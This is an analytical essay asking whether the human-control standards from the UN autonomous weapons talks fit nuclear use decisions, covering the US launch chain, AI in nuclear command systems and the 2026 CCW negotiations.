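# Meaningful human control and nuclear weapons: do the standards of the autonomous weapons debate fit nuclear use?

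## Two kinds of decision: using an autonomous weapon and using a nuclear weapon

Meaningful human control is the principle that people should have enough information, time and power over a use of force for it to count as their decision. It has no agreed legal definition. The idea developed in the debate over autonomous weapons, which states have discussed since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose protocols restrict arms such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Governments have since begun to speak of human control over nuclear weapons too, and several have promised to keep it. They are using terms that diplomats developed for a different kind of decision.

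### Autonomous weapons and the loop

An autonomous weapon system, once someone activates it, selects targets and applies force to them without further human action. A loitering munition of this kind might circle over an area until its sensors pick up an enemy radar, then dive on it. Whoever launched the munition chose the area and the type of target, but not the particular radar or the moment of the strike, and may not have known what stood beside the radar.

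Much of the fear about such weapons comes from that gap. Civilians may move into the area after launch, or a sensor may mistake a tractor for a tank, and afterwards it can be hard to say who decided to attack the target that was hit. The multilateral talks have therefore centred on accountability, judgement and the ability to intervene, according to *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), written for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). The International Committee of the Red Cross told a CCW meeting in 2015 that humans should keep significant control over a weapon's "critical functions", meaning selecting and attacking targets.

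The usual shorthand for a person's role in these decisions is the "loop". With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person authorises it. With a human on the loop, it acts unless a person stops it. With the human out of the loop, it acts without a person to authorise or stop it. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* gives roughly these definitions, taking the first from a 2012 US Defense Department policy. A naval gun that shoots down incoming missiles could in principle wait for an officer to approve each shot, fire unless the officer cancels, or fire with nobody watching.

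The labels describe only a person's place in the sequence. An officer who has two seconds to decide and sees only a symbol on a screen still counts as being in the loop. Being in the loop also does not mean steering the weapon all the way to its target, which is rarely possible. Su and colleagues report that defenders of the American approach find the phrase misleading for this reason and prefer to talk about human judgement. According to the Arms Control Association, there are no agreed definitions or guidelines for how AI tools might be used in nuclear operations.

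### From detection to launch

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, procedures and systems that warn of attack, support the decision on nuclear use and carry orders to nuclear forces. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) gives an estimate of about 250 ground, space and airborne systems for the United States. The term has no standard scope, so two governments could make the same pledge about NC3 and mean different things by it. In China, according to Su and colleagues, it refers mainly to the software in technical command-and-control systems, while the American definition includes planning, decision making and the direction of forces.

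The American process is the best documented. Knight-Boyle (2025) traces it in detail in *All the King's Weapons*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists. It starts years ahead, when the president issues guidance on what nuclear forces should achieve if deterrence fails. Defence officials turn this into more specific instructions, and military planners choose targets and match weapons to them. Lawyers check the options against the law of armed conflict. The results go into the "black book", a set of ready strike plans that stays near the president at all times. Planners at Strategic Command, the headquarters responsible for US nuclear forces, revise the plans constantly. For example, if Russia dismantles missile silos, they remove those targets.

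Infrared satellites are the first to detect a launch, picking up the heat of a large rocket engine almost as soon as it ignites. Ground stations pass the data to Strategic Command, the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) and the Pentagon's command centre. The satellites, ground radars and the systems that process their data make up the early warning system.

Warning teams then assess whether an attack is under way and tell their commanders how confident they are. US practice relies on "dual phenomenology", which the Congressional Research Service describes as the use of two independent sources based on different physical principles, such as infrared satellites and radar. Radar detects a launch later than satellites do. Ground radars could identify an intercontinental missile about ten minutes after launch, depending on where it came from, and a president under pressure might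 decide before the radar data arrives.

Consultation starts with staff, who bring in advisers to check the warning against other intelligence, then more senior officials, and eventually the president. In a massive surprise attack, the president would probably join at once. The commander of Strategic Command would brief the options. Any of the other advisers might be out of reach, and the president does not have to ask for their advice or follow it. Once the discussion turns to strike options, the officer in charge of the Pentagon's command centre convenes a formal nuclear decision conference.

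The president alone makes the decision. A former military aide compared the simplified list of options in the black book to a "Denny's breakfast menu". The president can also ask for an option that is not on the list. Planners can put together a small new strike fairly quickly, with a hurried legal review, but in a crisis they would not have time to build one with hundreds of weapons and new objectives. The president can also wait for an incoming attack to land. Experts estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to choose if missiles were already on their way.

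The president proves his identity with a code from a plastic card, the "biscuit", and the command centre turns the order into an encrypted message of about 150 characters. The message contains the chosen plan, the launch time, and the codes that authenticate the order and unlock the weapons. This can take only a minute. Launch crews compare the codes with those in their safe. Five crews of two officers each control a squadron of 50 land-based missiles, and two crews turning their keys are enough to fire them, even if the other three refused. Land-based missiles can leave within two minutes of the order and submarine missiles in about fifteen, and nobody can recall or disarm them after launch.

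People are "in the loop" at every stage of this chain, which is about as much human involvement as a weapon system can have, but most of them do not judge whether to use nuclear weapons. The warning teams judge whether an attack is real, and the crews check whether an order is authentic. Service members must carry out all legal orders to launch, the Council on Foreign Relations notes, and the system prioritises carrying out the president's decision quickly. Two-person rules and locks protect well against an unauthorised launch but much less against a mistaken launch that has been authorised.

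Everything so far assumes that the military wakes the president. The political scientist Peter Feaver distinguishes this from a case in which the president wakes the military, wanting to use nuclear weapons when no missiles are in flight. The formal steps are much the same, but no incoming attack limits the time to decide. Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that he would have begun by asking whether the circumstances were extreme and vital interests were at stake, and that a "no" would have been cause to pause and talk. The same procedure leaves a good deal of room for deliberation when the president wakes the military but very little when the military wakes the president, and any standard of human control has to work for both cases.

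### Launch on warning, and how other states decide

Launch on warning is a posture that lets a state launch its nuclear forces after it detects an attack but before the attack lands. Its main rationale is that an incoming strike could destroy missiles in fixed silos. A leader can act on sensor reports without waiting for an explosion to confirm them, but is not obliged to fire. US officials tend to call the posture "launch under attack", stressing that several independent sensors would have to establish the attack. Su and colleagues find that term misleading because the missiles would still launch before any enemy warhead exploded.

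Outside analysts apply both terms to Russia. The US government has claimed that China may be moving toward a similar posture, and a retired Chinese missile-force officer, Yang Chengjun, has said that his country can retaliate before enemy weapons land. India's position is less clear. Like China, it has a policy of no first use, but some analysts think it is developing a launch-on-warning capability, partly because it now stores some missiles in canisters that allow crews to mount the warheads in advance. No first use and launch on warning can coexist, since a state may regard an attack in flight as the first use. A state that waited for the detonation would face a different decision, with fewer doubts about the facts and perhaps more time.

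States also differ in who decides. India has published more about its command structure than most. Its Nuclear Command Authority has a political council, which alone can authorise nuclear use, and an executive council, which supplies information for the decision. A separate cabinet committee on security reviews readiness, the targeting strategy for retaliation and the procedures for alert and launch. The prime minister chairs the political council and, according to Euronews (2017), has the final say, so the other members may act more as advisers than as voters. Pakistan's rules are stricter, requiring consensus among the members of its council for a launch order, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Whose Finger Is on the Button?*. An analysis in War on the Rocks groups both countries with Britain and Israel, where governments expect a collective decision even if the prime minister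 could legally act alone.

In the United States, France and North Korea, one leader can order a strike. Sources disagree about Russia. War on the Rocks counts it among the states where the president decides alone, whereas the Union of Concerned Scientists thought the president, the defence minister and the chief of the general staff would probably all have to approve. For China, the public evidence is largely a military text from 2004, which suggests that the Central Military Commission, or possibly its chair alone, holds the authority. These accounts are old and describe formal powers. No one knows how a council would behave with missiles in the air.

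### Where AI comes in

Automation has been part of NC3 since the cold war. SIPRI (2024), in a background paper on nuclear weapons and AI, describes early warning software that identifies a launch, works out its trajectory and sends the result to human operators to validate, all by following rules its developers wrote. Similar programs help to transmit launch orders and target missiles. The newer interest is in machine learning, where software finds patterns in data instead of following written rules. Whether NC3 "already uses AI" depends on the definition. SIPRI counts the rule-based programs as AI, while *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) reserves the term, in the nuclear context, for systems that learn from large datasets.

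Su and colleagues find that discussion of AI in NC3 concentrates on strategic warning, targeting and decision support. In these uses, software gathers, filters or interprets information or suggests options, while a person formally decides. Saltini (2025), in *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems*, gives more concrete examples. Nuclear-armed states may want AI to vet possible missile launches before anyone alerts the leadership, spot launch preparations in satellite images, tell one type of attack from another, and weigh possible responses.

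How much of this has happened is mostly secret. General Anthony Cotton, as head of Strategic Command, said it would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making" while keeping a human in the loop. Asked in 2025 about AI in NC3, Britain's defence ministry said that research into the risks of AI in sensitive applications was under way. In December 2024 the commander of Russia's Strategic Rocket Forces called replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons "currently impractical", and said that even the AI meant for some routine tasks still needed study. As of October 2025, Su and colleagues had found no direct link between AI and states' efforts to build launch-on-warning capabilities.

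There is better public evidence for AI in systems adjacent to NC3. India has planned a fleet of 50 AI-enabled surveillance satellites, and the US agency that analyses satellite imagery has planned to spend heavily on labelled data to train its models. Saltini points out that adjacent systems can affect escalation even if AI is never used in NC3. A standard that applied only to NC3 would not cover them.

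The two subjects overlap when a nuclear weapon is itself autonomous. Russia has been developing Poseidon, an autonomous nuclear-armed underwater vehicle, and President Putin said in February 2024 that its testing was almost complete. A nuclear weapon that chose its own target would be an autonomous weapon in the full sense, but a vehicle can also navigate by itself to a target that a person chose. Su and colleagues (2025) thought that no autonomous nuclear system was yet in operation.

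### The two decisions side by side

| | Using an autonomous weapon | Using a nuclear weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Commanders and operators, who set the task; the weapon picks the individual target | A national leader, alone or with a small council |
| How often | Potentially many times a day in a war | Twice in war, both times in August 1945 |
| How much time | Often hours or days before activation; seconds, or none, once the weapon engages | Minutes if missiles are in flight; no fixed limit if the leader starts the process |
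| On what information | Knowledge of the area, the type of target and the weapon; after activation, the weapon's own sensors | Reports from satellites, radars and intelligence, which pass through several layers of staff |
| Scale of effect | Usually a vehicle, a military site or a group of people | From one detonation to the destruction of whole countries |

*The Finger on the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2019) opens with a remark that illustrates the last row of the table. In 1973, President Nixon told a group of congressmen that he could pick up a telephone and 25 minutes later 70 million people would be dead.

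The table describes present arrangements, and its first row was not always true. In July 1945 General Carl Spaatz received a directive to drop the first atomic bomb on one of four named cities as soon as the weather allowed after about 3 August, and to drop more as they became ready. The secretary of war and the army chief of staff had approved it. Knight-Boyle reads the documents as showing that President Truman neither initiated the order nor took part in selecting the targets. In form, the directive is closer to the left-hand column than to the right, because superiors fixed the permitted targets and the earliest date and somebody else decided the rest. Sole presidential authority came later, as a policy that can be changed.

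A more lasting difference is whether the machine contributes before or after the human decision. A person decides to use an autonomous weapon, and the machine then determines the target, time and place. In a nuclear decision, much of the machine's contribution comes earlier, in the warning that reaches the leader and perhaps in the options that come with it. People worry that an autonomous weapon might act without them. A person would almost certainly give the order to use a nuclear weapon, but might do so because of misleading information from a machine.

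The CCW covers only conventional weapons. What its members agree about human control applies to nuclear forces only if states separately decide that it should, and the delegates drafted it with other weapons in mind. Some politicians have linked autonomous weapons to nuclear launch. A 2023 bill in the US Congress would have barred the use of federal money to launch a nuclear weapon by means of an autonomous weapons system. Banning autonomous launch is easier than working out whether the main elements of the CCW debate (judgement suited to the context, predictability, limits in time and space, and the ability to intervene) are useful when a head of government makes the decision.

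Each element should therefore be tested in the same way, by asking what it is for, what assumptions it rests on about the weapon, the people and the situation, and whether those assumptions hold for nuclear use. If they don't, the element's purpose may still be worth serving, and nuclear decisions then need some other way to serve it.

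## What the autonomous weapons talks mean by human control

The British campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" to the debate in April 2013. The British government had just told Parliament that its weapons would always be under human control. Article 36 replied that this promise meant little until the government explained what the control consisted of, and asked it to commit to meaningful human control over individual attacks. The word "individual" was important because a general can control a campaign, and an engineer can control how a weapon's software behaves, without either of them thinking about the strike that kills a particular person.

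Heather Roff and Richard Moyes developed the idea in a 2016 briefing paper for the group. They began with two cases they expected almost everyone to reject. In one, a machine applies force with no human control. In the other, a person presses a fire button whenever a computer indicates a target, without really understanding what is going on. They argued that to rule out both, the technology has to be predictable, reliable and transparent, and its users need accurate information about their objective, the weapon and the surroundings. They also argued that a person must be able to judge and act in time, and that someone must be accountable afterwards.

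The idea spread quickly in the CCW talks. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint report by SIPRI and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), credits it with shifting the discussion from definitions of technology to people's role in using force. By 2019 the CCW's group of governmental experts had affirmed 11 guiding principles, including that humans must keep responsibility for decisions on using weapons because accountability cannot pass to a machine.

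The experts had not agreed on a term for what humans must do. Delegations spoke of appropriate, sufficient or adequate levels of human judgement, involvement, supervision or authority. The United States preferred "appropriate levels of human judgment", the phrase in its directive on autonomous weapons. Boulanin and colleagues think all these terms express much the same concern, and that the real disagreements are about how and when people should exercise control.

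### Two conditions from philosophy

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave the phrase a more exact meaning in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They adapted John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which people control an action if it comes from a process that responds to reasons and is their own. They turned this into two conditions, "tracking" and "tracing".

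Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people and to the relevant facts around it. An anti-vehicle mine fails badly because it will explode under a school bus just as it would under a lorry full of troops, despite the overwhelming reason not to blow up the bus. The system can include the people and procedures around a machine, so a crude weapon may pass if somebody watches the road and can switch the weapon off.

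Tracing requires that at least one designer, commander or operator of the system underst

both what it can do and that others may rightly blame them for its effects. People can therefore be responsible for an outcome because of an earlier decision. Drunk drivers may be unable to steer at the moment of a crash, but they are responsible for it because they chose to drink and then drive. Similarly, commanders who send out a munition after testers have warned them that it confuses tractors with tanks are responsible if it attacks a tractor, even though the munition selected the target.

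On this account, having a person fire the weapon is neither necessary nor sufficient for meaningful human control. An operator who fires on a computer's advice, without training or understanding, directly affects events but may fail the tracing condition. A weapon that nobody supervises could in principle satisfy both conditions. The conditions are hard to turn into a rule. An inspector can check whether a weapon has an off switch, but can't check whether it responds to the right reasons until there is agreement on what those reasons are and whose reasons count.

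### The SIPRI and ICRC framework

Boulanin and colleagues are more practical. They ask why people need control over an autonomous weapon, who should exercise it, when, and by what means.

Their reasons start with the user not knowing exactly what the weapon will hit, where or when. The weapon strikes when its sensors pick up something that matches a "target profile", a set of technical indicators that stand for a type of target. This uncertainty makes it hard to apply international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, which requires attackers to make judgements about particular situations and to limit the effects of their weapons. Whether an attack would cause excessive civilian harm is a question of value, which no calculation can settle. The facts behind the judgement may also change between the weapon's activation and its strike, and users cannot limit effects they cannot foresee.

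Experts at the 2019 workshop behind the report disagreed about whether better technology could solve these problems. Some thought that as weapons became more sophisticated, commanders could give them more tasks and would need less control during an attack. Others replied that legal duties fall on people, who must use their own judgement however good the machine is. Both groups accepted the same kinds of practical measures as a minimum, so governments can discuss those measures without first resolving this disagreement.

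The ethical case for human control rests on two arguments. The first is about results, chiefly the danger to civilians from a weapon whose effects are partly unpredictable. The second is about how the decision is made, and requires that a person reason about whether to take a life, be able to give those reasons and face others who contest them. Someone who uses an autonomous weapon is further from the consequences in time and space, and understands less about what they will be. Autonomous weapons also leave less room for mercy. A soldier may decline to shoot an enemy whom the law would allow him to kill, but a weapon that fires when something matches its target profile will fire unless someone is watching and has the time and means to stop it. Taken strictly, the second argument would rule out nearly all autonomous weapons, perhaps with an exception for those that attack uninhabited military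 objects such as incoming missiles.

Armed forces have their own reasons to want control. A weapon that hits the wrong target wastes ammunition, may kill friendly troops and can wreck a plan. But armed forces also want autonomous weapons because they are fast and can keep working when the enemy jams the radio link. That speed makes them difficult to supervise. People who mostly watch a machine work tend to lose track of the situation and then struggle to take over. They also tend to accept the machine's output without enough scrutiny, which is known as automation bias.

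The weapon's users must exercise control, and Boulanin and colleagues define users as everyone who plans, decides on or carries out an attack. Designers also matter, but the ICRC has argued that control during development cannot be enough, because battlefield conditions vary too much for anyone to foresee.

When users must make their legal judgements depends on when an attack begins. Some lawyers think it begins when the weapon detects or selects a target. Boulanin and colleagues think it begins at activation, because from then on anything in the area that fits the target profile is in danger, even if the sensors have not yet found it. On their view, users must make these judgements before activation, for the whole period in which the weapon might strike. If an attack began only at selection, the machine would start it, possibly hours after any person had last thought about it.

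The means fall into three groups:

- **Limits on the weapon's use.** Users can restrict the type of target, the task, the duration and area of operation, and the scale of the effects. They can also require a way to deactivate the weapon and a fail-safe in case something goes wrong.
- **Control of the environment.** Users can choose a place without civilians, or keep civilians out for as long as the weapon is active.
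- **Interaction between person and machine.** Users can supervise the weapon and intervene when necessary.

Measures in one group can often make up for weaknesses in another. Restricting a weapon to warships or incoming missiles may be enough in some settings, because these targets are military by nature and remain so while the weapon operates. A bridge is a lawful target only while it serves a military purpose, which can end at any time, so attacking one would also require real-time control of the surroundings. Boulanin and colleagues conclude that users would have to supervise the weapon in all but the most static and predictable settings.

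The UN Secretary-General's 2024 report on autonomous weapons, A/79/88, shows how similar governments' views had become. It collects views that dozens of states submitted at the General Assembly's request. In these submissions, human control usually means that people understand the weapon well enough to foresee its effects and can judge the particular situation, restrict targets, duration and area, and step in to stop the weapon. These abilities correspond to the four main elements of the CCW debate. The Secretary-General called for a binding treaty by 2026 that would prohibit weapons operating without human control or oversight.

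### A munition that hunts radars

Suppose a commander wants to destroy the mobile radars that guide an enemy's air defences, but does not know exactly where they are. The commander has a loitering munition that homes in on radar signals. Before launch, the staff programs it to attack only certain military radars, inside a box ten kilometres on each side, for thirty minutes.

| Measure | What it does | What can still go wrong |
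|---|---|---|
| Only certain military radars | Keeps the munition from diving on lorries, houses or people | A civilian radar may emit a similar signal |
| A box of ten by ten kilometres | Gives the staff a known piece of ground to check for villages, hospitals and civilian radars | A mobile radar may park beside a school |
| Thirty minutes | Limits how far the situation can drift from what the staff knew at launch | People can arrive within minutes |
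| One munition with a small warhead | Caps the damage from a mistake | Anyone close to the radar may still die |
| An uninhabited area | Removes most of the people whom a strike could hurt | The staff may be wrong about who is there |
| A video link and an abort command | Lets an operator call off a dive on the wrong object | The enemy may jam the link, or the operator may have only seconds |

Objects that are military by nature are much less likely than other lawful targets to have become civilian by the time of a strike. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) lists military radars among them. The ICRC wanted to restrict autonomous weapons to such objects, but the negotiators had dropped that rule from their draft. The restriction would not protect people standing next to a radar or the crew inside it. Killing the crew is lawful but still raises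 the ethical questions.

The area and time limits depend on each other, because the staff can rely on their check of the box only until other people could reach it. A car travelling at 60 kilometres an hour covers 30 kilometres in half an hour, so a family that was nowhere near the box at launch could be beside the radar when the munition dives. In five minutes the same car covers only five kilometres, and the staff could check most of the roads from which it might come.

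Even with these limits, the commander approves a set of possible strikes in advance rather than choosing the radar, and the munition carries out one of them. If the set is small and the staff knows enough about it, approving the set comes close to approving each strike in it. If the box covered a whole province and the munition could circle for two days, nobody could seriously claim to have considered everything it might hit. The abort command can stop a strike the planners failed to anticipate, but only while the link works and somebody is paying attention. The limits on target, area and time hold even if the link fails, provided the munition ditches harmlessly when its thirty minutes run out.

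### The negotiators' wording

Governments could support "meaningful" human control before they agreed on what it required, which made it a good term for opening a negotiation. In 2023 the CCW's members gave the expert group a more demanding task, to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (mandate quoted in Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). The group's Dutch chair wrote a draft, the "rolling text", and revised it after each session. In this draft, the standard became "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

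The new phrase allowed for different kinds of supervision, which a ship's defences against incoming missiles and a weapon searching for targets in a city plainly need. The experts had already recognised in 2019 that some measures might apply everywhere and others only in certain circumstances. The phrase also combined "judgement", which suited the United States, with "control", the word many other governments and campaigners wanted. Campaigners found the compromise acceptable. Article 36 (2024) treated an early version of the phrase as equivalent to meaningful human control, and Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) called the choice of term less important than what it stands for.

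The compromise also had a drawback, because in practice the state using the weapon will usually decide what is appropriate in a given context. How far the phrase constrains that state therefore depends on the requirements listed under it, which the negotiators changed repeatedly.

The November 2024 draft included a ban on using weapons that operate without context-appropriate human control and judgement, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. By January 2026, Human Rights Watch was complaining that the draft still contained duties on human control but no longer made clear that weapons without it should be banned. The chair had meanwhile moved the clause because, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, its old place was for existing humanitarian law and its new place was for obligations specific to autonomous weapons. The move implied that the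 human control requirement did more than restate current law, and several governments disputed that.

The wording on predictability was even less settled. An earlier draft called on states to make the effects of these weapons adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to the people responsible for using them. That language was gone by January 2026, but similar requirements returned in the July draft report. In August the ICRC praised them, along with paragraph 36, which set out four specific measures for putting human judgement and control into practice.

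The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after American and Russian diplomats had spent nearly 15 hours of the last day revising it behind closed doors. According to a Washington Post investigation summarised in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), the two delegations removed the words "predictable" and "reliable", along with a requirement for people to review military targets identified by AI before an attack. Human Rights Watch found that references to explainability and traceability had also been removed. The review requirement would have applied both to fully autonomous weapons and to cases in which software proposes a target and a person approves it.

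The clause on human control was kept but reworded. The 2026 wording that delegates discussed at the end was "control and human judgment". In this order, "human" describes only the judgement, so a suspicious reader could think a machine exercises the control. According to a United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the earlier wording but accepted the new one because the text makes clear elsewhere that humans exercise the control. The phrase as Greece and Turkey quoted it does not include "context-appropriate". The older language is still used outside the negotiations, and the full title of the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement from November, refers to "meaningful human control".

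The report also describes what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon system. The central test, quoted by the legal scholar Aurel Sari in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), is whether weapons and other components "operating together" can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operator. Sari points out that this could cover a loose network in which one sensor finds a target, a second confirms it and a separate weapon fires. Equipment that is not itself a weapon might then count as part of one.

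According to a United Nations transcript, the chair explained on the last day how the test applies to groups of targets. He distinguished a particular group that the attackers have chosen, such as one enemy formation, from a category within which the system selects the targets. The munition in the example fits the description because "certain military radars in this box" is a category. A munition sent after three radars that the staff had already located might not fit it.

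### Russia's objection

Russia has argued for years that terms such as "meaningful human control" have no settled meaning in international law, and that introducing them only politicises the talks. It holds that existing humanitarian law is sufficient and that each state should decide what form human control takes.

No treaty on the conduct of war defines meaningful human control, so a state that accepted the phrase as binding could not be sure what it had agreed to. But the law of war already relies on terms that nobody has defined precisely. Attackers must take "feasible" precautions and must not cause "excessive" civilian harm, and military lawyers have given these words meaning through decades of practice. The vagueness of "meaningful human control" is therefore a reason to work on a definition, and only a government that does not want a new rule would treat it as a reason to reject the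 term altogether.

Russia also objects more to the term than to the measures. In its 2024 submission to the Secretary-General, it described human control as an important limit on autonomous weapons and mentioned restrictions on targets, time, area and scale, and an operator's ability to intervene and shut a weapon down. These resemble the measures SIPRI and the ICRC proposed. The full expert group had agreed in 2023 that states should limit targets, duration, geographical scope and scale when necessary. Limits on use therefore have much wider support than any phrase that would make them a legal standard.

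Other governments share part of the Russian position. Before the report was adopted in September, Turkey put on record its understanding that the references to control and human judgement create no legal standard beyond existing humanitarian law and do not require constant, direct control of a weapon at every phase of its use. So a state can join the consensus on the wording while maintaining that it does not change the law.

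### The conference and the vote of autumn 2026

The expert group's report contained non-binding recommendations and left the decision on a treaty to the CCW's review conference in Geneva in November 2026. More than 70 states had by then accepted the chair's draft as a basis for negotiations. Human Rights Watch, in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), judged even the weakened version good enough to start negotiations from.

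*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold 2026) describes the conference from a pro-treaty perspective. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. But the CCW works by consensus, so one government can block any decision. Russia's delegation reportedly insisted that it had no instructions to agree to any negotiations. Treaty supporters gave way step by step through the last night. At about two in the morning they offered to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions", and Russia reportedly objected to both expressions. By half past three the delegates had settled on a decision to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without agreeing on its content or legal status.

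Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that the decision extends the talks among the CCW's 128 member countries by two years, to 2028. The talks could still produce a binding protocol, but any member, including Russia or the United States, could block it.

The result was very different in the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports the autumn 2026 vote. Support was about the same as in December 2024, when 166 states voted for a resolution on the subject and only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against. These resolutions are not binding, and the large majorities have not changed the positions of the governments that can block agreement in Geneva.

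## Whose judgement, and about what: national leaders and the law of war

When diplomats developed the autonomous weapons framework's standard of judgement suited to context, they were thinking of someone other than a national leader, and of a question other than whether to use nuclear weapons. The standard nonetheless looks like the easiest part of the framework to apply to nuclear weapons, because a national leader already makes that decision in person.

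That person is a commander or operator, who judges whether the target of a particular attack is lawful, whether the harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military gain, and whether the facts have changed since launch. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives an example of such a change. A brigade launches a swarm of drones at a formation of tanks that aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. The commander approved an attack on a formation, and it is uncertain whether that approval covers hunting the tanks one by one.

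Some users of autonomous weapons exercise much less judgement. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes ten autonomous drones that struck a field near Bakhmut in 2024 and killed at least two soldiers. The drones' users made a judgement only about the field. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead", the drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said of the area his customers select.

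A president who hears that missiles are on their way has other things to decide: whether the attack is real, who launched it, what response, if any, would serve the country, and whether a limited strike would end the war or widen it. National doctrines add further questions. Su and colleagues note that Russia's doctrine, updated in November 2024, calls for judgements about how serious a conventional threat is and how badly an attack has damaged critical state or military infrastructure. In 2018 the United States said it might respond with nuclear weapons to "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks", so somebody would have to decide whether, for example, a cyberattack that shut down the power grid was significant enough.

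These questions are about other governments' intentions and a country's interests, and no target profile or legal checklist can settle them. That is a good reason for a political leader to answer them. It also means a leader could answer them all carefully without considering who would die in the strike.

Someone still has to make the judgements that the law of war requires of a commander. A bunker under a city may be a lawful target, for example, but attacking it may cause excessive harm to the city. In the United States, most of these judgements are made in advance, when planners prepare the options and the defence secretary approves them.

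The planners assess the targets before a crisis, and the president, who must decide during it, may know little about those targets. Suppose planners approve a strike on missile silos near a town, assuming that the silos are full. If the enemy has already fired the missiles, the strike would kill just as many people in the town, but most of the military gain that justified it would be gone. In the autonomous weapons talks, checking for such changes is part of the commander's job. In a nuclear crisis, the head of Strategic Command might point out the change, or the president might ask about it, but only if one of them thought to do so in the few minutes available.

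### Two American standards

The United States has one written standard for autonomous weapons and another for nuclear weapons. The standard for autonomous weapons is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This phrase first appeared in the U.S. Department of Defense's 2012 directive on autonomy in weapon systems, *DoDD 3000.09*, and the Pentagon kept it when it revised the directive in 2023. The standard for nuclear weapons comes from the Biden administration's Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022, a public statement of nuclear policy.

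| | Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Nuclear Posture Review (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Who must have a role | "commanders and operators" | "a human" |
| What they contribute | "human judgment" | Being "in the loop" |
| What it applies to | "the use of force" | "informing and executing decisions by the President" to start or end nuclear use |
| How much is necessary | "appropriate levels" | "all actions critical to" those decisions, "in all cases" |
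| What the government undertakes | To design weapons that "allow" people to exercise judgement | To "maintain" a human in the loop |

Su and colleagues consider the conventional standard the lower bar. It is lower in one respect, because it permits a weapon to select and strike a target without anyone approving that target. As Just Security points out, nobody has formally defined "appropriate levels", and American diplomats told a UN meeting in 2016 that the right level varies with the circumstances. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, argued in War on the Rocks in 2025 that the judgement required is the accountable decision, made before a weapon is deployed, to authorise force. On that reading, a commander can meet the standard even if they later lose contact with the weapon.

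But the conventional standard is higher in another respect, because it requires judgement. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's announcement of the 2023 version, a related rule obliges everyone who authorises, directs or operates such a weapon to act with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war. The nuclear standard is stricter about where people must be involved, but it requires only that a human be in the loop, so an officer who passes on a computer's warning without understanding it satisfies the standard. A better nuclear standard would require informed judgement at every critical action.

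The nuclear standard also covers only the work of informing the president's decision and carrying it out. It assumes that the president will decide and sets no test for how the decision is made. This is understandable, since the officials who write such documents work for the president, but it leaves the most important judgement in the process outside the standard.

Britain also describes human control differently for conventional and nuclear weapons. For conventional weapons, its defence ministry speaks of meaningful human control achieved through "context-appropriate human involvement", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. For nuclear weapons, Britain promises "human political control" at all times, according to the Arms Control Association. The word "political" specifies what kind of person must be in charge, unlike the American phrase "a human".

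By late 2026 both American standards had changed or were under revision. In June the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year after that. The memorandum calls for AI systems that respect the chain of command, and defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. It does not mention human judgement. In late July, Just Security described the update as still pending. The deadline was in early September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it.

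The nuclear wording changed slightly in May 2026, when the Trump administration submitted its national report for the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The report promised to keep a human in the loop "for informing and executing the President's decisions" on nuclear use. It dropped the phrase "all actions critical to" from the 2022 wording, which had required a person at every critical action. One person somewhere in the process might satisfy the new version. The Arms Control Association reads the sentence as reaffirming the old policy, and the change may only have been meant to shorten it. Congress had already adopted a narrower version in its defence act for fiscal year 2025, which protects "positive human actions" in executing the president's decisions but does not mention informing them.

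The June memorandum may have had a larger effect. In October 2024 the Biden administration issued a memorandum on national security uses of AI and an accompanying framework, which prohibited agencies from using AI to remove the human in the loop for actions critical to informing and executing the president's nuclear decisions. The Trump memorandum rescinds the earlier one "and associated guidance", so this explicit prohibition appears to have lapsed, though the promise made to other governments in May still stands. The White House also ordered a new policy on AI in national security systems and a classified annex, and either could restore the prohibition.

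### Could any nuclear use be lawful?

A main purpose of human control over autonomous weapons is to ensure that attacks comply with international humanitarian law. Human Rights Watch (2023), in its review of the revised American directive, called human judgement essential for this. The argument depends on the assumptions that some attacks with the weapon are lawful and others are not, and that a person is needed to tell them apart. The first assumption is disputed for nuclear weapons.

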